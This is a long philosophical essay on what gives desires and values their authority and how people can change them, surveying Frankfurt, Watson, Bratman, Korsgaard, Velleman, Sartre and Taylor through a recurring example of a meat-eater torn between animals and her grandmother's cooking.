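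Being outside someone's control is a weak form of objectivity. A person cannot control a fear of spiders either, and the fear gives her no reason to think spiders are dangerous. Frankfurt's claim about authority therefore depends mostly on his other condition, that the lover is wholeheartedly in favour of loving as she does. This is why he says that she accepts the authority of her love as legitimate and not merely inescapable.

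### How far loves can change

Frankfurt says that no one can start or stop loving something merely by choosing to, though he does not say that people's fundamental values are fixed. A person can sometimes make love more or less likely by arranging her circumstances, but sometimes nothing she does has any effect. For example, a man who wants to love his new wife's son cannot just decide to, but he can take the boy fishing every Saturday and hope. He tries because he already loves the boy's mother, as one would expect if every reason for changing comes from something a person cares about.

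According to Frankfurt, some concerns are universal and do not change. Nobody can be indifferent to staying alive, avoiding crippling injury, having some contact with other people, or being free of chronic suffering and endless boredom. A sensible person may choose death to escape misery, but we could not understand someone who wanted death or misery for its own sake. Frankfurt still regards these concerns as contingent, because human nature could conceivably have been different. He says only that people suppose, "rightly or wrongly", that its most basic features cannot change.

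Most of what a person loves depends on her character and experience. Frankfurt remarks that love comes and goes even within a single life. But a wholehearted lover cannot set out to end her love. Moving away and never writing might weaken it, but she can't bring herself to do these things *in order to* weaken it, because she has no desire for that result. If she could, her love would already be less than wholehearted.

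A person can therefore work towards a new love for the sake of an old one, but she can try to end an old one only after she has begun to have reservations about it. By then, part of the change has happened without her choosing it. If the meat-eater's concern for animals is wholehearted, she will not try to get rid of it to make family dinners easier, but grief, boredom or a quarrel with her fellow campaigners might still weaken it.

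Moran thinks Frankfurt understates what people can do about what they love, because Frankfurt treats whatever lies outside immediate control as not up to us. Very little is under a person's immediate control. Moran gets himself to work on most days, but he cannot do so just by deciding to. People cannot choose their beliefs at will either, but they are still active when they reason their way to one. This seems right, and Frankfurt could accept most of it. The remaining disagreement is about whether reasoning can change what someone loves by showing her that it does not deserve her love, or only by showing her more about what it is.

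In earlier work, Frankfurt went further and said that some loves make a person who she is. His example was Agamemnon, the Greek king who had to choose between his daughter and his army. On Frankfurt's account, as Velleman reports it, the choice ruptured Agamemnon's will so badly that in a sense the man he had been no longer existed. Velleman points out that Agamemnon must have survived sacrificing his daughter, because his wife later murdered him for it. People do say after a divorce or a loss of faith that they no longer know who they are. Velleman thinks their picture of themselves has broken down, and that they can replace it in time.

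How hard someone should resist a change of values depends partly on whether they would survive it. Velleman describes fundamentalist Christian students who find a class discussion of same-sex marriage threatening to their identities. If changing their minds would end their existence, they could refuse to reconsider on grounds of self-preservation. If they would lose only a familiar picture of themselves, they have some reason to be cautious but much less reason to refuse. Velleman takes the second view, which is more believable because people who have lost their faith remember having had it and can explain what it was like.

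### Getting it wrong about what one loves

On Frankfurt's view, people can be wrong about what they love in several ways. He describes a person who cares about both worldly success and peace of mind, and finds that pursuing one interferes with the other. Learning more about what each involves may show her which she loves more. She can also be wrong about the object of her love. A man may devote himself to a political movement and find out that its leaders have been lying about its aims. And people are often wrong about themselves, since what they love is a fact about the will and does not depend on what they believe. (How well people know their own values is partly a question for experiments.) The meat-eater may sincerely believe that she loves animals and then discover, when a local shelter asks for volunteers, that she only loved the idea of being an animal lover.

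Frankfurt says that once someone knows all she can about herself and the things she cares about, there is nothing else for her to get right. Many philosophers disagree because they think a person could know all of this and still love something that does not deserve it.

Wolf (2024), in *Meaning in Life and Why It Matters*, shares much of Frankfurt's starting point. When she visits her brother in hospital or stays up all night sewing her daughter's Halloween costume, she acts from love, and neither self-interest nor duty explains her actions. But Wolf argues that we cannot talk about meaning in people's lives without accepting some objectivity about value. Suppose a man wholeheartedly spends forty years copying out old telephone directories, knowing what they are and that he loves doing it. Frankfurt cannot say that the man has made a mistake, but on a view like Wolf's, his life lacks something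 even if he never notices.

The New York Sun's *Contemplating the Philosophy of Love* quotes a passage that serves as Frankfurt's answer. He wrote that the function of love is to make people's lives meaningful and in that way good for them to live, not to make people good. By that standard the copyist is doing well. In the Tanner Lectures, Frankfurt adds that the value of things could not determine what to love, because everyone recognises many valuable things that have no place in her own life. That is true, but Wolf can accept it, because an object's worth might be necessary for a love to be well placed without being enough to determine what anyone should love.

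Cruel loves are a more serious problem for Frankfurt's theory than pointless ones. He admits that what other people care about may require them to destroy what we love, and that neither side need be mistaken. They may have to "separate or to slug it out". He calls this discouraging but says it is a fact of life, not a defect in his theory. He is right that we can't expect a theory of value to end wars. But the victim of a cruel movement thinks that what its members love is not worth loving, not merely that it differs from what she loves, and Frankfurt can only treat her judgment as an expression of what *she* loves.

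Frankfurt's view is strongest for love of particular people. A mother who asked whether her son was worth loving before she loved him would have misunderstood something about love. The view is weaker for causes and ideals, which Frankfurt treats the same way. People ask what a cause is for before they devote their lives to it, and they often leave when they stop believing the answer.

Christine Korsgaard, one of three commentators in the published version of the lectures, argued in *Morality and the Logic of Caring* (2006) that caring has its own logic, which may commit a person to moral requirements even if she does not care about morality. If so, a gangster who loves only his family might already be committed to more than he thinks. Frankfurt's lectures contain a partial reply. He observes that people respond very differently to wrongdoers than to bad reasoners, and he thinks that if immorality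 were a failure to follow an argument, it would reveal how clever someone was and very little about his character. This counts against the idea that wrongdoing is only an error of reasoning, but it does not show that the gangster's love for his own children commits him to nothing regarding anyone else's. *Taking Ourselves Seriously and Getting It Right* (2010), a review, says that Korsgaard misunderstood Frankfurt on how the self is related to the will, but also that Frankfurt needed to explain wholehearted identification and ambivalence more clearly.

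### The man who loved and hated his father

Frankfurt's case for the authority of love depends on the love being wholehearted. Velleman suspects that wholeheartedness appeals to people as an ideal because they fear their own mixed feelings, and his main evidence is Freud's case of the Rat Man.

The Rat Man would repeatedly do something and then undo it, or think something and then contradict it. Most of his hostile thoughts were conscious, but he had disguised their meaning. He often thought of harm coming to his father and insisted that these were mere "trains of thought" and not wishes. He redirected his anger at Freud and at himself. When he first told Freud the worst of his thoughts, he broke off to assure Freud that they were entirely foreign to him.

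Freud traced the illness to the man's repression of his hatred. Velleman sees a similar danger in Frankfurt's advice to disown a conflicting desire, and thinks the man should have accepted his hostility as part of himself. Anger towards someone we love stays raw if we keep it separate from our other feelings about him, and letting them mix makes it easier to live with.

Velleman accepts Frankfurt's distinction between repressing a feeling and consciously rejecting it, but Frankfurt's Tanner Lectures make the distinction less secure. He compares the rejection of an unacceptable desire to an immune response, which a person may mount without knowing it, and he lists repression among the barriers the person puts up.

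His main example is also very unlike the Rat Man. Frankfurt imagines suddenly wanting to kill the son he loves, though nothing between them has prompted the desire. He says that this desire gives him no reason to kill his son, not even a weak one that his love outweighs. That is convincing, partly because the desire is unprompted, whereas anger at a parent is usually a response to something the parent did. A woman whose father drank through her childhood may be angry because he let her down, and if she treats the anger as foreign to her, she overlooks something true about him.

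Frankfurt has a better reply, because he does not think that a person must outlaw every desire that conflicts with her love. She can also accept such a desire as her own and rank it low among her priorities. Without repressing anything, the woman can regard both the anger and the love as hers, tell her father what his drinking did to her, and have no doubt that she will look after him. Frankfurt had also said that wholeheartedness is compatible with inner opposition, as long as the person is firmly on one side. This answers the charge that wholeheartedness *must* be repression, but Velleman's warning still applies to people who become wholehearted by disowning whatever conflicts with their love.

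Some people, though, cannot rank what they feel, and it is not obvious that they should try. In a passage that Moran quotes, Frankfurt compared a divided will to a self-contradictory belief and said that both are bound to fail. Moran replies that contradictory beliefs cannot both be true, whereas two conflicting desires may both be for things worth having. Someone who cannot bear the conflict may give up one of them too soon, when tolerating it for a while might have led to a way to have both. Feldman and Hazlett also argue in *Fitting Inconsistency and Reasonable Irresolution* that ambivalence is sometimes appropriate. Jech (2009) argues in *Wholehearted Love* that Frankfurt cannot explain why everyone should want to be wholehearted unless he allows that reason, or something else besides caring, can show that some things are better to love than others.

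Frankfurt knew that undivided love is rare. He wrote that often the best one can say is that part of a person loves something and part of her does not, and he assumed that lovers are never ambivalent only to keep his discussion simple. In a footnote he allowed that some conflicts within a person have no solution, so that she must either cut herself off from part of herself or live with the turmoil. The meat-eater who loves both animals and her grandmother's cooking may be in this position, and if so, she cannot decide which to favour by asking what she loves.

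Michael Bratman, another of the commentators, put more weight on stability than on necessity. A person can stand by a commitment because she has thought it through and sees no good reason to reconsider, even though she could give it up. The meat-eater could adopt a rule of eating meat only at her grandmother's table and keep to it for years, while her love of animals and of her grandmother's cooking stayed the same. Frankfurt could ask why she keeps to the rule on a day when neither love moves her, and the reason would have to be something other than love.

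## Values as judgements, policies or identities

The meat-eater may keep to a rule of eating meat only at her grandmother's table, even on a day when she feels nothing in particular for pigs. She may think that causing needless suffering is wrong, she may simply have decided to live this way, or she may feel that breaking the rule would make her someone she could not respect. Philosophers have developed each of these reasons into a theory of what gives a desire its authority. They agree that one more desire about desires would not stop the regress of authority, and they try to stop it with a judgement, a policy or an identity.

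### Thinking something worth doing

In his 1975 essay "Free Agency", reprinted beside Frankfurt's paper in *Free Will* (Watson, 1982), Watson concluded that valuing something, by which he meant thinking it good, is different from desiring it. In one of his examples, a squash player who is losing badly has an urge to hit his opponent with the racquet. In another, a mother bathing a screaming baby suddenly feels like drowning it. Both want to do something they see no value in, not even a value that other considerations outweigh.

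He also compared two men who abstain from sex. One has decided that celibacy would be the most fulfilling life for him, but he counts sex as a real good that he is giving up. The other believes that his sexual desires are the devil's work and sees no loss in never satisfying them. Because those desires make him miserable, he may still have a reason to get rid of them, but a cold shower would do that as well as sex.

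Watson distinguished a person's *valuational system*, the ends and principles behind her judgements about what to do, from her *motivational system*, which is whatever moves her to act. She acts freely to the extent that the first determines the second. A kleptomaniac's thefts are unfree because his desire to steal operates independently of what he thinks worth doing.

This gives reason a larger role than David Hume gave it. In terms of Jeffrey's formula, Hume's view was roughly that reason can correct a person's probabilities and work out the consequences, but cannot determine *u*, what ultimately matters to her. Watson sided with Plato, who thought reason also determines what has value and how much. If Plato was right, an argument can change the meat-eater's final ends as well as her beliefs about how to achieve them.

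It also explains why the regress might stop. A person who judges that something is worth doing has already taken a stand, which merely wanting to do it would not show. The meat-eater can question any of her values, but only by relying on others she still accepts. Watson argued that if she disowned all of them at once, she would have no standpoint left and would no longer be an agent.

Frankfurt made much the same argument about love, and it had the same limit. The fact that a person must start from some values does not show that they are the right ones. But judgements have an advantage over loves because they are supposed to depend on reasons. If the meat-eater learns that she was wrong about what pigs can feel, she can change her mind without waiting for her concern to fade.

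### Being persuaded

On Watson's theory, people change their values when someone persuades them or when they persuade themselves. A man who becomes convinced that he owes something to people not yet born may start to want their welfare for its own sake. For this to work, his judgement has to produce the new desire. According to a review of R. Jay Wallace's essay collection *Normativity and the Will* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, rationalists must treat it as a basic requirement of reason that people adjust their desires, including their desires for final ends, to their beliefs about value.

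In *Might desires be beliefs about normative reasons for action?*, Alex Gregory argues that wanting to do something just is believing that one has a reason to do it. This would explain why people offered a spare plane ticket to China decide whether they want it by thinking about the food, the sights and the weather. Hunger seems to be a counterexample, since it comes and goes regardless of what anyone believes, but Gregory distinguishes the feeling of hunger from the desire to eat. Someone on a religious fast may feel hungry without wanting to eat, and people who order dessert often want to eat it without feeling hungry. He also separates desire from motivation, so on his view a smoker who knows she should quit does want to quit but cannot get herself to do it.

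If Gregory is right, the meat-eater will stop wanting bacon as soon as she is convinced that its taste is no reason to eat it. But this mostly renames her problem, because she would still have the impulse she had hoped to lose, the one that makes her mouth water and might still take her to the fridge.

Scanlon (2002), in *Reasons and Passions*, gives a more realistic account of what persuasion leaves unchanged. He distinguishes between a consideration's *seeming* to be a reason and a person's *assessment* of whether it is. When he is annoyed with a colleague, it may seem to him that an incident is worth mentioning at a department meeting because it makes the colleague look bad. Even after he decides that this is a bad reason, it may still seem like a good one. Scanlon thinks such seemings belong to a person even if she always overrules them, because they are the kind of thing that ought to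 respond to her judgement.

He illustrates this with a husband who has no doubt that his wife's feelings matter but never thinks of them when making plans. The husband knows this about himself and always goes back to check. His wife may be grateful for the effort and still wish he did not need to make it. Most people would say that he values her feelings less fully than a husband who thinks of them unprompted, although both men make the same judgement. A person who has just accepted an argument about animals is often in a similar position, with the right opinion but needing to remind herself of it whenever she reads a menu.

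### Watson's second thoughts

Watson later decided that he had made people too rational. In "Free Action and Free Will" (1987), he wrote that he had confused valuing something with judging it good. For example, someone can sincerely judge that opera is one of the great human achievements without caring about it at all.

More seriously, people can wholeheartedly favour doing what they do not think best. Suppose a surgeon believes he should spend his free weekends with his children, but goes rock climbing instead, loves it and feels no regret. By Watson's 1975 standard his action is unfree, like the kleptomaniac's, because it goes against his judgement. But nothing in him resists, and he would say that climbing was what he really wanted to do. Watson called such cases "perverse", and accepted that the person is not estranged from his own will.

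A defender of the judgement theory might say that the surgeon must at least see climbing as good in some way. Many philosophers hold that this is true of every intentional action, and Tenenbaum's *The Guise of the Good* sets out this thesis and its variants. Watson was willing to grant it for the sake of argument. But it does not support his original theory, in which a person's standpoint consisted of principles and ends that she would defend, because the surgeon would not defend spending his weekends climbing. Derek Baker points out that people often begin deliberating by asking what they want to do, not what they ought to do, as the surgeon may have done. He argues that their answer can partly determine what they most want.

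Another problem is where the judgements come from. Watson knew that some attitudes only sound like judgements. A man brought up to think divorce wicked may still feel that it is, even though he sees no justification for staying in his own marriage. Watson attributed this feeling to the man's upbringing and did not count it among his values. He also knew that a strong desire can distort a person's judgement while it lasts. He therefore limited a person's values to those they would state in a calm moment when they were not deceiving themselves.

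Someone with a thorough enough upbringing would pass that test. In his introduction to the 1982 anthology, Watson objected that Frankfurt's theory could not deal with the citizens of *Brave New World*, whose rulers condition them from infancy to be content with their place. He added in a footnote that the objection applied equally to his own essay. A citizen who calmly judges that his caste is the best one to belong to has a complete valuational system designed by someone else.

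### Whether beliefs face the same regress

We can ask whether a judgement is really the person's own, just as we can with a desire. In *Desires…and Beliefs…of One's Own*, Sayre-McCord and Smith criticise Frankfurt because his hierarchy offers no good way to answer this question for beliefs. Wanting to have a belief, and wanting it to guide one's actions, is closer to wishful thinking than to identification.

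One proposal is that a belief is a person's own if it is stable enough to be characteristic of her. A woman may be equally confident that the Sydney Swans are the best team in Australian Rules football and that her son is a responsible supermarket employee. A few bad results would change her mind about the Swans, but hardly anything would change it about her son. Her belief about her son is therefore her own in a way that her belief about the Swans is not. This stability involves no higher-order attitude that would itself need support, so it does not lead to a regress.

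But it does not give the belief any authority either. Sayre-McCord and Smith say that a belief can be stable because the evidence for it is overwhelming or because the person clings to it whatever the evidence, as the mother does. The same goes for desires. An alcoholic may wish that her desire to drink had no effect on her, yet it may be so central to who she is that she could not honestly disown it. They regard this as a strength of their account, since people should be able to recognise things in themselves that they disapprove of. They think autonomy requires something more, including a belief about what one has reason to do.

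Beliefs about value also face a regress, but it is the ordinary one in which any reason can prompt a request for another. If the meat-eater is asked why she objects to factory farms, she may say that the animals suffer there. If she is then asked why that matters, she may have nothing to add. If it is true that suffering is bad, she can reasonably stop there, because her grasp of that truth, rather than a further attitude, entitles her to the belief. If there are no such truths, her judgement is just another product of her upbringing. The judgement theory can therefore answer the regress of authority, but only if there are truths about value.

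### Deciding what to count as a reason

Bratman accepted Watson's objection to Frankfurt and looked for an attitude other than desire to settle conflicts between desires. *Reflection, Planning, and Temporally Extended Agency* (2000) starts from the facts that adults reflect on their motives, make plans that organise what they do later, and think of themselves as lasting long enough to finish what they start. His theory uses planning and this sense of persisting over time to explain how reflection can have authority.

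Bratman treats an intention as part of a plan, and a policy as a general intention about how to act in a certain kind of situation. He calls policies about what to give weight to when deciding *self-governing policies*. On his view, a desire is a person's own when she has a policy of treating it as a source of reasons and that policy does not conflict with her other self-governing policies.

Suppose a man's business partner cheated him. He badly wants revenge, but he has watched his father spend ten years on a feud, so he adopts a policy of giving his wish for revenge no weight. A year later, a firm that may hire the partner calls to ask about him. Following his policy, the man considers only what the firm needs to know and what would be fair, and does not count the chance to harm the partner as a reason for a damning answer. He may still tell the firm about the fraud, and the partner may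 lose the job, because the policy allows actions that hurt the partner as long as the hurt is not a reason for them. The man still wants revenge, and may enjoy the outcome more than he would like to.

According to the review of Bratman's *Structures of Agency* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, such a policy has authority because of how it connects a person to herself over time. John Locke had explained a person's identity by links such as memory. A memory refers back to the person's earlier self, and an intention refers forward to the later self who will carry it out. Beliefs and desires may last just as long, but their function is not to tie a person's earlier and later selves together. Bratman argues that because policies help make her one person over the years, she controls her desires when her policies control them.

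Values are much easier to change if they are policies. Nobody can decide to believe that revenge is worthless, but the man can decide today to stop giving it weight in his decisions. He may even believe that a little revenge would be fair and still not want to live that way. Bratman treats valuing in general as having policies of this kind, so on his account people can value things beyond what they judge to be best. A mother can give her own child's welfare more weight than that of two other children without believing that her child matters more than they do. Bratman's account does not make clear why her policy is not irrational if she also accepts that the other children's welfare is more important, a question raised in the review.

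The review raises another difficulty with the revenge example. The man might reason that he wants revenge, that a damning answer would get it, and that he will therefore give one. Or he might start from the thought that revenge would be justified, without considering his own desires. Bratman says that the policy rules out both lines of reasoning. The reviewer doubts this, because the second does not mention the desire that the policy is about. People with a grudge usually reason in the second way, telling themselves that the other person deserves it. To rule this out, the policy would have to cover revenge itself as well as the desire for it, and a policy of never treating revenge as a justification is hard to distinguish from an opinion about revenge.

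Sayre-McCord and Smith turn this into a dilemma. If someone can have a policy of treating a desire as providing reasons while believing that it provides none, it is not clear why the policy should make the desire her own in any important sense, since she is only acting as if it mattered. If she cannot, the policy seems to contain the judgement that Bratman was trying to do without. He could reply that there is a middle case, in which she thinks the reasons allow several ways of living and adopts a policy in favour of one. That seems right, but it gives policies authority only within the limits of what she judges the reasons to allow.

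Bad policies can also hold a life together. In *The Count of Monte Cristo*, Edmond Dantès escapes from prison and organises the following years around a coherent plan to punish the men who put him there. When a child dies as a result, he begins to doubt his right to continue. On Bratman's theory, the policy of revenge represents where Dantès stands, and the doubt has no authority until he revises the policy. But he has a reason to revise it only because he already learns something from the doubt. In *Rational Planning Agency* (2017), Bratman considers the related question of whether the norms that require planners to be consistent and stick to their plans would survive a planner's own reflection on them. If a policy's authority depends on that reflection, it does not come from planning alone.

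### Being someone who could not do that

Christine Korsgaard argued that a person's conception of who she is stops the regress. In *The Sources of Normativity* (1996), she started from people's ability to step back from an impulse and ask whether to act on it. Once they have asked, they need a reason, because the strength of the impulse does not settle the question. Korsgaard thought that reasons come from *practical identities*, such as being someone's mother, a doctor or a Quaker. A practical identity is "a description under which you value yourself", so a man who has been a landlord for thirty years lacks that identity if he never thinks of himself as a landlord.

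An identity gives a person reasons by ruling out certain actions. A doctor who learns a patient's secret does not normally consider selling it, because a doctor would not do that. Korsgaard held that a person who violates the identities that matter most to her loses her integrity and, in a sense, stops being herself.

People can give up most of these identities. A priest may leave the Church, and a soldier may come to think of himself as an ordinary man who was handed a rifle. But Korsgaard argued that people cannot give up their identity as human beings while they go on acting for reasons. A human being, for her, is a reflective animal that needs reasons to act, and nobody can act for reasons without some practical identity. The need for a practical identity comes from being human rather than from any particular role, so whoever treats one of her roles as a source of reasons is already treating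 her humanity as one. On this view, people can change a great many of their values, but they can reject one identity only from the standpoint of another.

The philosopher G. A. Cohen replied in the same book with the example of an idealised Mafioso, who sees no point in relieving suffering or keeping promises as such but lives by a code of strength and honour. When the code requires something hideous and he is tempted to run away, he steels himself, because he could not live with himself if he failed. He has everything that Korsgaard's doctor has, so if identity creates obligations, he seems obliged to break a shopkeeper's legs when his code requires it.

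Korsgaard accepted much of this. She said that the Mafioso's obligations are real in a sense, because he endorses the code on reflection and that endorsement binds him. But she thought he had a deeper obligation to give up the role. If he kept asking why strength and honour matter, he would find that their importance to him depends on the value he places on his own humanity. That would commit him to valuing other people's humanity too, which he could not do while remaining a Mafioso.

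Korsgaard's reply works only if valuing his own humanity commits the Mafioso to valuing everyone's. She defended that step by arguing that reasons, like the meanings of words, cannot be private. On her view, if the shopkeeper begs him to stop, the Mafioso cannot hear this as mere noise, and once he understands it, he has accepted that the shopkeeper's reasons have some force for him. It is doubtful that understanding requires this, since extortion itself depends on understanding why the victim wants to avoid injury. Without this step, Korsgaard has explained how a person's values bind her but not how she could discover that they are bad.

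Thomas Nagel, another commentator in the book, thought that she had the explanation backwards. If someone accepts death rather than betray his friends to their killers, it may be true that he could not have lived with himself otherwise, but the reason is what the betrayal would have done to his friends. The same applies to the meat-eater if she says that she is not the kind of person who could work in a slaughterhouse. Her identity does influence what she will do, and may keep her steady when her sympathy fails. But she would probably defend that identity with a judgement about the animals.

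### A motive nobody can step back from

In the usual philosophical account of action, a desire and a belief cause an intention, which causes a movement. Velleman objected in "What Happens When Someone Acts?" (1992) that the person does nothing in this account. He imagined meeting a friend to settle a minor disagreement. They quarrel, and he says things that end the friendship. Later he realises that in the weeks before the meeting his old grievances had hardened into a decision to end the friendship, and that this decision made his remarks harsher. This fits the usual account, since his desires caused a decision and the decision caused what he said. But he might reasonably feel that he had neither made the decision nor carried it out, and that his remarks came from his resentment rather than from him.

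To find out what was missing, Velleman asked what an agent does when her motives conflict. His answer was that she considers them as reasons and then adds her support to one side. He proposed that this support comes from her desire to act in accordance with reasons. That desire strengthens whichever of her other motives seems to provide the strongest reason, so she can act on the stronger reason even when a competing urge is stronger.

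Velleman argued that the desire to act on reasons does not restart the regress, because a person cannot stand apart from it as she can from a craving. To disown a motive, she has to consider it critically and withhold her support. If she tried this with her desire to act on reasons, she would be looking for a reason to reject it, and so would already be moved by it. She can get rid of it only if she stops thinking about what to do. A later paper, *Possibility of Practical Reason* (Velleman, 1996), took up the dispute over whether something can be a reason for a person only if it appeals to an inclination she already has. A motive that every agent shares might satisfy both sides, because all reasons would then depend on an inclination that nobody who acts could lack.

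In *Agency and Alienation*, Jennifer Hornsby objects that Velleman need not have had the problem he was trying to solve. She imagines Jane, who receives a complete account of the nerve impulses involved when someone moves his arm, but the account never mentions a human being. Jane will not find anyone moving an arm in it, and more detail about the nerves would not help. Hornsby thinks that an account consisting only of mental states causing one another similarly leaves out the agent from the start, and that adding another state will not bring her back. For Hornsby, the agent is simply the human being who acts. This is persuasive about what agents are, but it does not explain why the remarks to the friend seem less fully Velleman's own than a considered decision would have been, which his proposal was partly meant to explain.

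Another objection concerns the authority of whatever aim is supposed to be essential to agency. In 2006 the philosopher David Enoch imagined a "shmagent", who is very like an agent but lacks this aim, and asked why anyone should care about being an agent instead. Defenders of Velleman and Korsgaard answer that whoever asks this is asking for a reason, and so already has the aim. Enoch replied that being unable to leave a game does not give a person a reason to play it. Frankfurt's lover also regards her love as legitimate, whereas Velleman's argument establishes only that the motive he describes is inescapable. People may also not always have this motive. *Agency and Normative Self-Governance* resists the idea that practical reasoning must always look for a justification. Watson's perverse cases also count against it, as does the surgeon on his rock face, who was not looking for a justification.

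Velleman later described the motive as, in the philosopher Dave Ward's summary, a drive to act in ways that make sense to oneself. This brings him closer to Korsgaard, because what makes sense for a person to do depends on who she takes herself to be. A colleague of Velleman's who studied rational choice told him that he had quit smoking by not thinking of himself as a smoker. Weighing pros and cons had not worked, because the next cigarette was always worth having and he could always quit after it. In Velleman's interpretation, the colleague pretended to be someone who had no craving and did not like the taste, and then got carried away with the pretence. Lighting a cigarette made no sense in that story, and he treated his withdrawal symptoms as odd irritations to ignore, until after a while he really had no craving and did not like the taste.

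The example offers a way of changing oneself that none of the other theories describes, although Velleman admits that the man's reasons were false when he acted on them. It also shows that the drive to make sense to oneself does little to determine what a person comes to value. The smoker already thought he would be better off without cigarettes, and used this drive to quit. Cohen's Mafioso could use it to become more ruthless, and his actions would make just as much sense to him. The meat-eater could come to see herself as a vegetarian, or as the granddaughter who keeps the family recipes going. She has good reasons for both, and wanting to act for reasons does not favour either.

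## Values as choices

If the meat-eater has good reasons to become a vegetarian and good reasons to keep cooking her grandmother's recipes, she may simply have to choose. The French philosopher Jean-Paul Sartre thought that nothing has value for a person until she chooses it, including her loves, her principles and her idea of who she is.

### The student and his mother

Sartre (1946), in *Existentialism Is a Humanism*, described a student who asked him for advice during the Second World War. The student wanted to join the Free French Forces in England to avenge his brother, who had died in the German offensive of 1940. But his father leaned towards collaborating with the Germans, and his mother, who lived alone with the student, had no other comfort. Staying would certainly help her, while leaving would plunge her into despair, and he might spend the war stuck in a Spanish camp or filling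 in forms in an office.

Sartre considered where the student might look for an answer. A Christian must love his neighbour, but the student's mother and the men fighting for France were all his neighbours. Kant forbade treating anyone merely as a means, but the student risked doing that to the fighters if he stayed and to his mother if he left. The student proposed to go by the strength of his feelings. Sartre objected that he could prove he loved his mother enough to stay only by staying, so that love could not help him decide. Advice would not help either, because anyone who picks a particular priest already knows roughly what that priest will say. Sartre told him, "You are free, therefore choose, that is to say, invent."

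Sartre thought people have to decide for themselves what any source of guidance means. Even someone who hears a voice has to decide whether it belongs to an angel. In prison, Sartre had met a Jesuit who grew up poor and fatherless, was unhappy in love and failed a military examination. The man took this as a sign that God wanted him for the religious life, though he could as easily have concluded that he should become a carpenter or a revolutionary.

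Sartre is right that when a person treats something as an authority, she is the one who gives it that role. This challenges theories that rest authority on love or identity, because Sartre would insist that Frankfurt's lover could stop accepting her love as legitimate and Korsgaard's doctor could stop valuing herself as a doctor. But interpreting something is different from inventing it. A doctor who interprets an X-ray can get it wrong. Sartre's argument about feelings also proves too little, because the student had lived with his mother for years, and the way he had treated her was evidence of how much he loved her before he decided anything.

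In *Being and Nothingness* (1943), Sartre traced a person's values to a *fundamental project*, the overall way of living that defines her. He called her choice of this project "absurd" because all her reasons depend on it, so she cannot have made it for a reason. That would stop the regress of authority, because if all authority comes from this choice, it makes no sense to ask what authorises it.

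Sartre denied that this makes values a matter of whim. People choose in situations they did not invent, and refusing to choose is also a choice. He compared choosing a morality to painting a picture. Nobody can say in advance what the artist ought to paint, but we do not call the painting irresponsible, and we can judge whether it is coherent. He also claimed that a person who chooses a way of life chooses it for everyone, which is hard to believe, since the student could stay with his mother without thinking that every son should. Some critics said that values cannot be serious if we choose them ourselves. Sartre replied that he regretted this, but that without God, people have to invent their values.

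### Why the student had a dilemma

The Canadian philosopher Charles Taylor used Sartre's example against him in "Responsibility for Self" (1976), which Watson reprinted in his 1982 anthology. Taylor accepted that the student might have to choose without a rule to guide him, but denied that the student had created the two claims on him. The dilemma is cruel because the student's mother may die of grief and the enemy has devastated his country, and both matter whatever he decides. If his own choices had created the claims, he could end the dilemma by cancelling one of them, and he could also create an agonising dilemma about whether to buy an ice cream.

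Taylor then removed the war from the example. In this version, a man with a sick mother and no rival duty is tempted to go on holiday to the Riviera. Clearly he ought to stay. On Sartre's theory this "ought" must come from a choice, and Taylor asked what such a choice could be like. If the man just finds himself staying, or suddenly feels that he owes it to her, he has not chosen anything. He might instead think it over and grow more convinced that he should stay, but that would mean he had recognised an obligation rather than created one.

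To choose between leaving for the Riviera and staying for his mother's sake, a man has to feel some attraction to each option. The Riviera's appeal is obvious. But he cannot yet be moved by the thought that he owes it to his mother to stay, because in Sartre's theory he will owe it to her only after he has chosen. So he can only follow his existing preference and call it his duty afterwards, which is what people usually mean by rationalising. If he ignores even his preferences, it is hard to see why his action would count as a choice.

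Sartre could reply that people do not deliberately select a fundamental project. He thought that a decision to marry or write a book usually expresses an earlier, more spontaneous decision. The student might then feel both claims because of a project he already has, and he could not cancel either without becoming a very different person. This would explain his agony, but Taylor's question then applies to the earlier decision. If something about the project appealed to the student when he took it up, he already cared about something, and if nothing did, it is unclear what made it a decision. And if people take up their projects this spontaneously, they can learn little from Sartre's theory about how to change their values on purpose.

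Taylor also noticed that Sartre exempted one value, freedom, from choice. Sartre called people who hide from their freedom cowards. He first presented this as a point of logic, because someone who blames her passions for her actions is mistaken about a fact. But he then argued that a person who understands her situation can only will freedom, for others as well as for herself. This would mean that she does not choose whether freedom matters, but if the argument fails, Sartre has no moral complaint against someone who chooses to deceive herself.

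### Putting a value into words

Taylor's account begins with Frankfurt's idea that people evaluate their desires. A hungry man who would also like to swim may put off lunch so that he can do both. He is weighing his desires, but he does not think badly of either. Taylor calls this *weak evaluation* and contrasts it with *strong evaluation*, in which a person judges a desire itself to be noble or base, worthy or unworthy. A soldier may refuse to run away because running would be cowardly, even if it would not keep him from anything else he wants.

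In weak evaluation, wanting something is enough to make it good, and a person gives it up only because circumstances prevent him from having everything he wants. But no change in circumstances would let the soldier be brave and also give in to cowardice, because resisting the urge to run is part of being brave.

The meat-eater evaluates her taste for meat strongly if she thinks it callous, and weakly if she only minds that it makes abstaining harder.

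Taylor thought that people do not choose their strong evaluations. They have a sense of what matters that they cannot fully express, and trying to put it into words partly changes it. His example is a man addicted to overeating who finds his craving for cream cake degrading and wants to recover his dignity. Then someone persuades him that it is only a question of harms and benefits, since the cake raises his cholesterol, makes it harder to climb stairs and may kill him early. He still wants to stop eating cake, but now so that he can enjoy more things rather than to regain his self-respect. His struggle feels different because his motive has changed. He may lose his longing for dignity once he believes that dignity has nothing to do with cake, whereas a mountain range keeps its shape however people describe it.

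Taylor thought that a person's account of what matters to her can be wrong, even though it partly shapes what matters to her, so some accounts are better than others. The man's adviser may think that the man's shame is really a childhood fear of losing his parents' love, transferred to food. The man may suspect that the adviser lacks the nerve to look at the adviser's own life in terms of dignity, and either of them could be deceiving himself.

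It is harder to say how she would find out that it was wrong. She can judge whether it is honest to smuggle a radio through customs by taking the standard of honesty for granted, but she has no further standard by which to judge her most basic ones. Taylor compared this to working on a philosophical problem, where people start with a badly formed question and hope to find better terms for it as they go. She can think about particular cases that trouble her, stay open to new ways of describing them, and rely on her unformed sense of what is important. But her upbringing helped form that sense, and if new words alter it, their feeling right afterwards is weak evidence that they were right all along. Taylor said that people's deepest evaluations are the least clear to them and the easiest to be deluded about.

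On this view, a person can choose whether to re-examine her values, and Taylor thought this made her responsible for them even though she did not choose them. The meat-eater cannot simply choose to see her appetite as innocent, but she can ask whether "weakness" is the right word for what she feels at her grandmother's table. If she comes to see the feeling as loyalty, she will no longer want quite the same thing when she eats there.

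### Two careers and a small pay rise

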